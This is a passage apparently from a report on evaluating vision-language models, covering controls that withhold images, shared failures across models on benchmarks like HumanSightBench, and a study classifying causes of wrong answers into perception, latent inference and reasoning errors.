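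Withholding the image is an easy control to add to any benchmark. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, it lowered Astra's score from 53.6% to 6.6%, so guessing explains little of what the model got right. In ActiveVision, GPT-5.5 solved two of the 85 items without the image. It did no better with the image when its reasoning was turned off.

The control that withholds the image measures how well a model can answer from the text alone, while the one that replaces an object tests whether the answer changes to match the image. A model can pass one and fail the other, as LLaVA-1.5 does on POPE.

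### Whether models fail for the same reasons

If different models fail on the same content, switching models or using one to check another won't help. Before Su and colleagues updated their results for GPT-6 Astra, all eight models failed on all three tries for 461 of the 2,876 questions (16.0%). Among counting questions, the share was 61.8%. Screening the questions with models may have raised both figures.

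Models that fail the same question sometimes give the same wrong answer and sometimes give different ones. In one picture from HumanSightBench, a speech bubble contains the misspelt word "cirto". Four leading models had three tries each, and all 12 answers were "grito", Spanish for "shout". This is strong evidence of a shared expectation that overrode the letters. Another question asked how many rings in a picture had a particular colour. The right answer was 106. The same four models all failed, giving totals from 16 to 171, and most changed their answer between tries.

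Guo and colleagues studied shared causes on a larger scale. They classified 8,573 failed answers to their questions about what scenes imply, using 11 possible causes in three groups:

- **Perception (53%)** covers mistakes about something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faces.
- **Latent inference (41%)** covers mistakes about something the scene only implies, such as an earlier event or a person's motive.
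- **Reasoning (5%)** covers wrong conclusions from facts the model had right.

The most common single causes were overlooking a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, a person or a person's role (20%). When at least five models failed the same question, a median of 80% of their failures on it had the same cause.

That 80% suggests that models share many weaknesses, but it probably overstates how similar they are. A model appears to have assigned the labels, and it may tend to explain every failure on a given question in the same way. The question also limits the possible causes. A model that wrongly decides whether a vehicle fits between two parked cars has most likely misjudged a size, whatever internal process led to the error. Size errors make up 62% of failures on questions about whether objects fit or work together.

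People could test the labels by classifying a random sample of the answers without seeing the labels given to other failures on the same question. They could also compare the wrong answers directly, as with the misspelt word, because the same unlikely wrong answer from two models is better evidence of a common cause than a shared label.

A separate experiment gives some support to the labels. Guo and colleagues let models use tools, such as zooming in on parts of an image, and classified the remaining failures in the same way. Over four combinations of model and tools, failures fell from 944 to 759. Missed cues fell from 154 to 110, as expected if the models could look again. Errors in which a model mistook overlap in the flat picture for alignment in depth hardly changed, from 102 to 101, and zooming in doesn't add information about depth. If the labels were arbitrary, the two kinds of error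 would probably have fallen by similar amounts.

Even accurate labels would describe the mistake in the answer, but not whether it arose in the encoder or the decoder. The benchmark also covers only part of the subject, because its developers rejected questions that a closer look at the image would settle, such as how many legs a pictured dog has.
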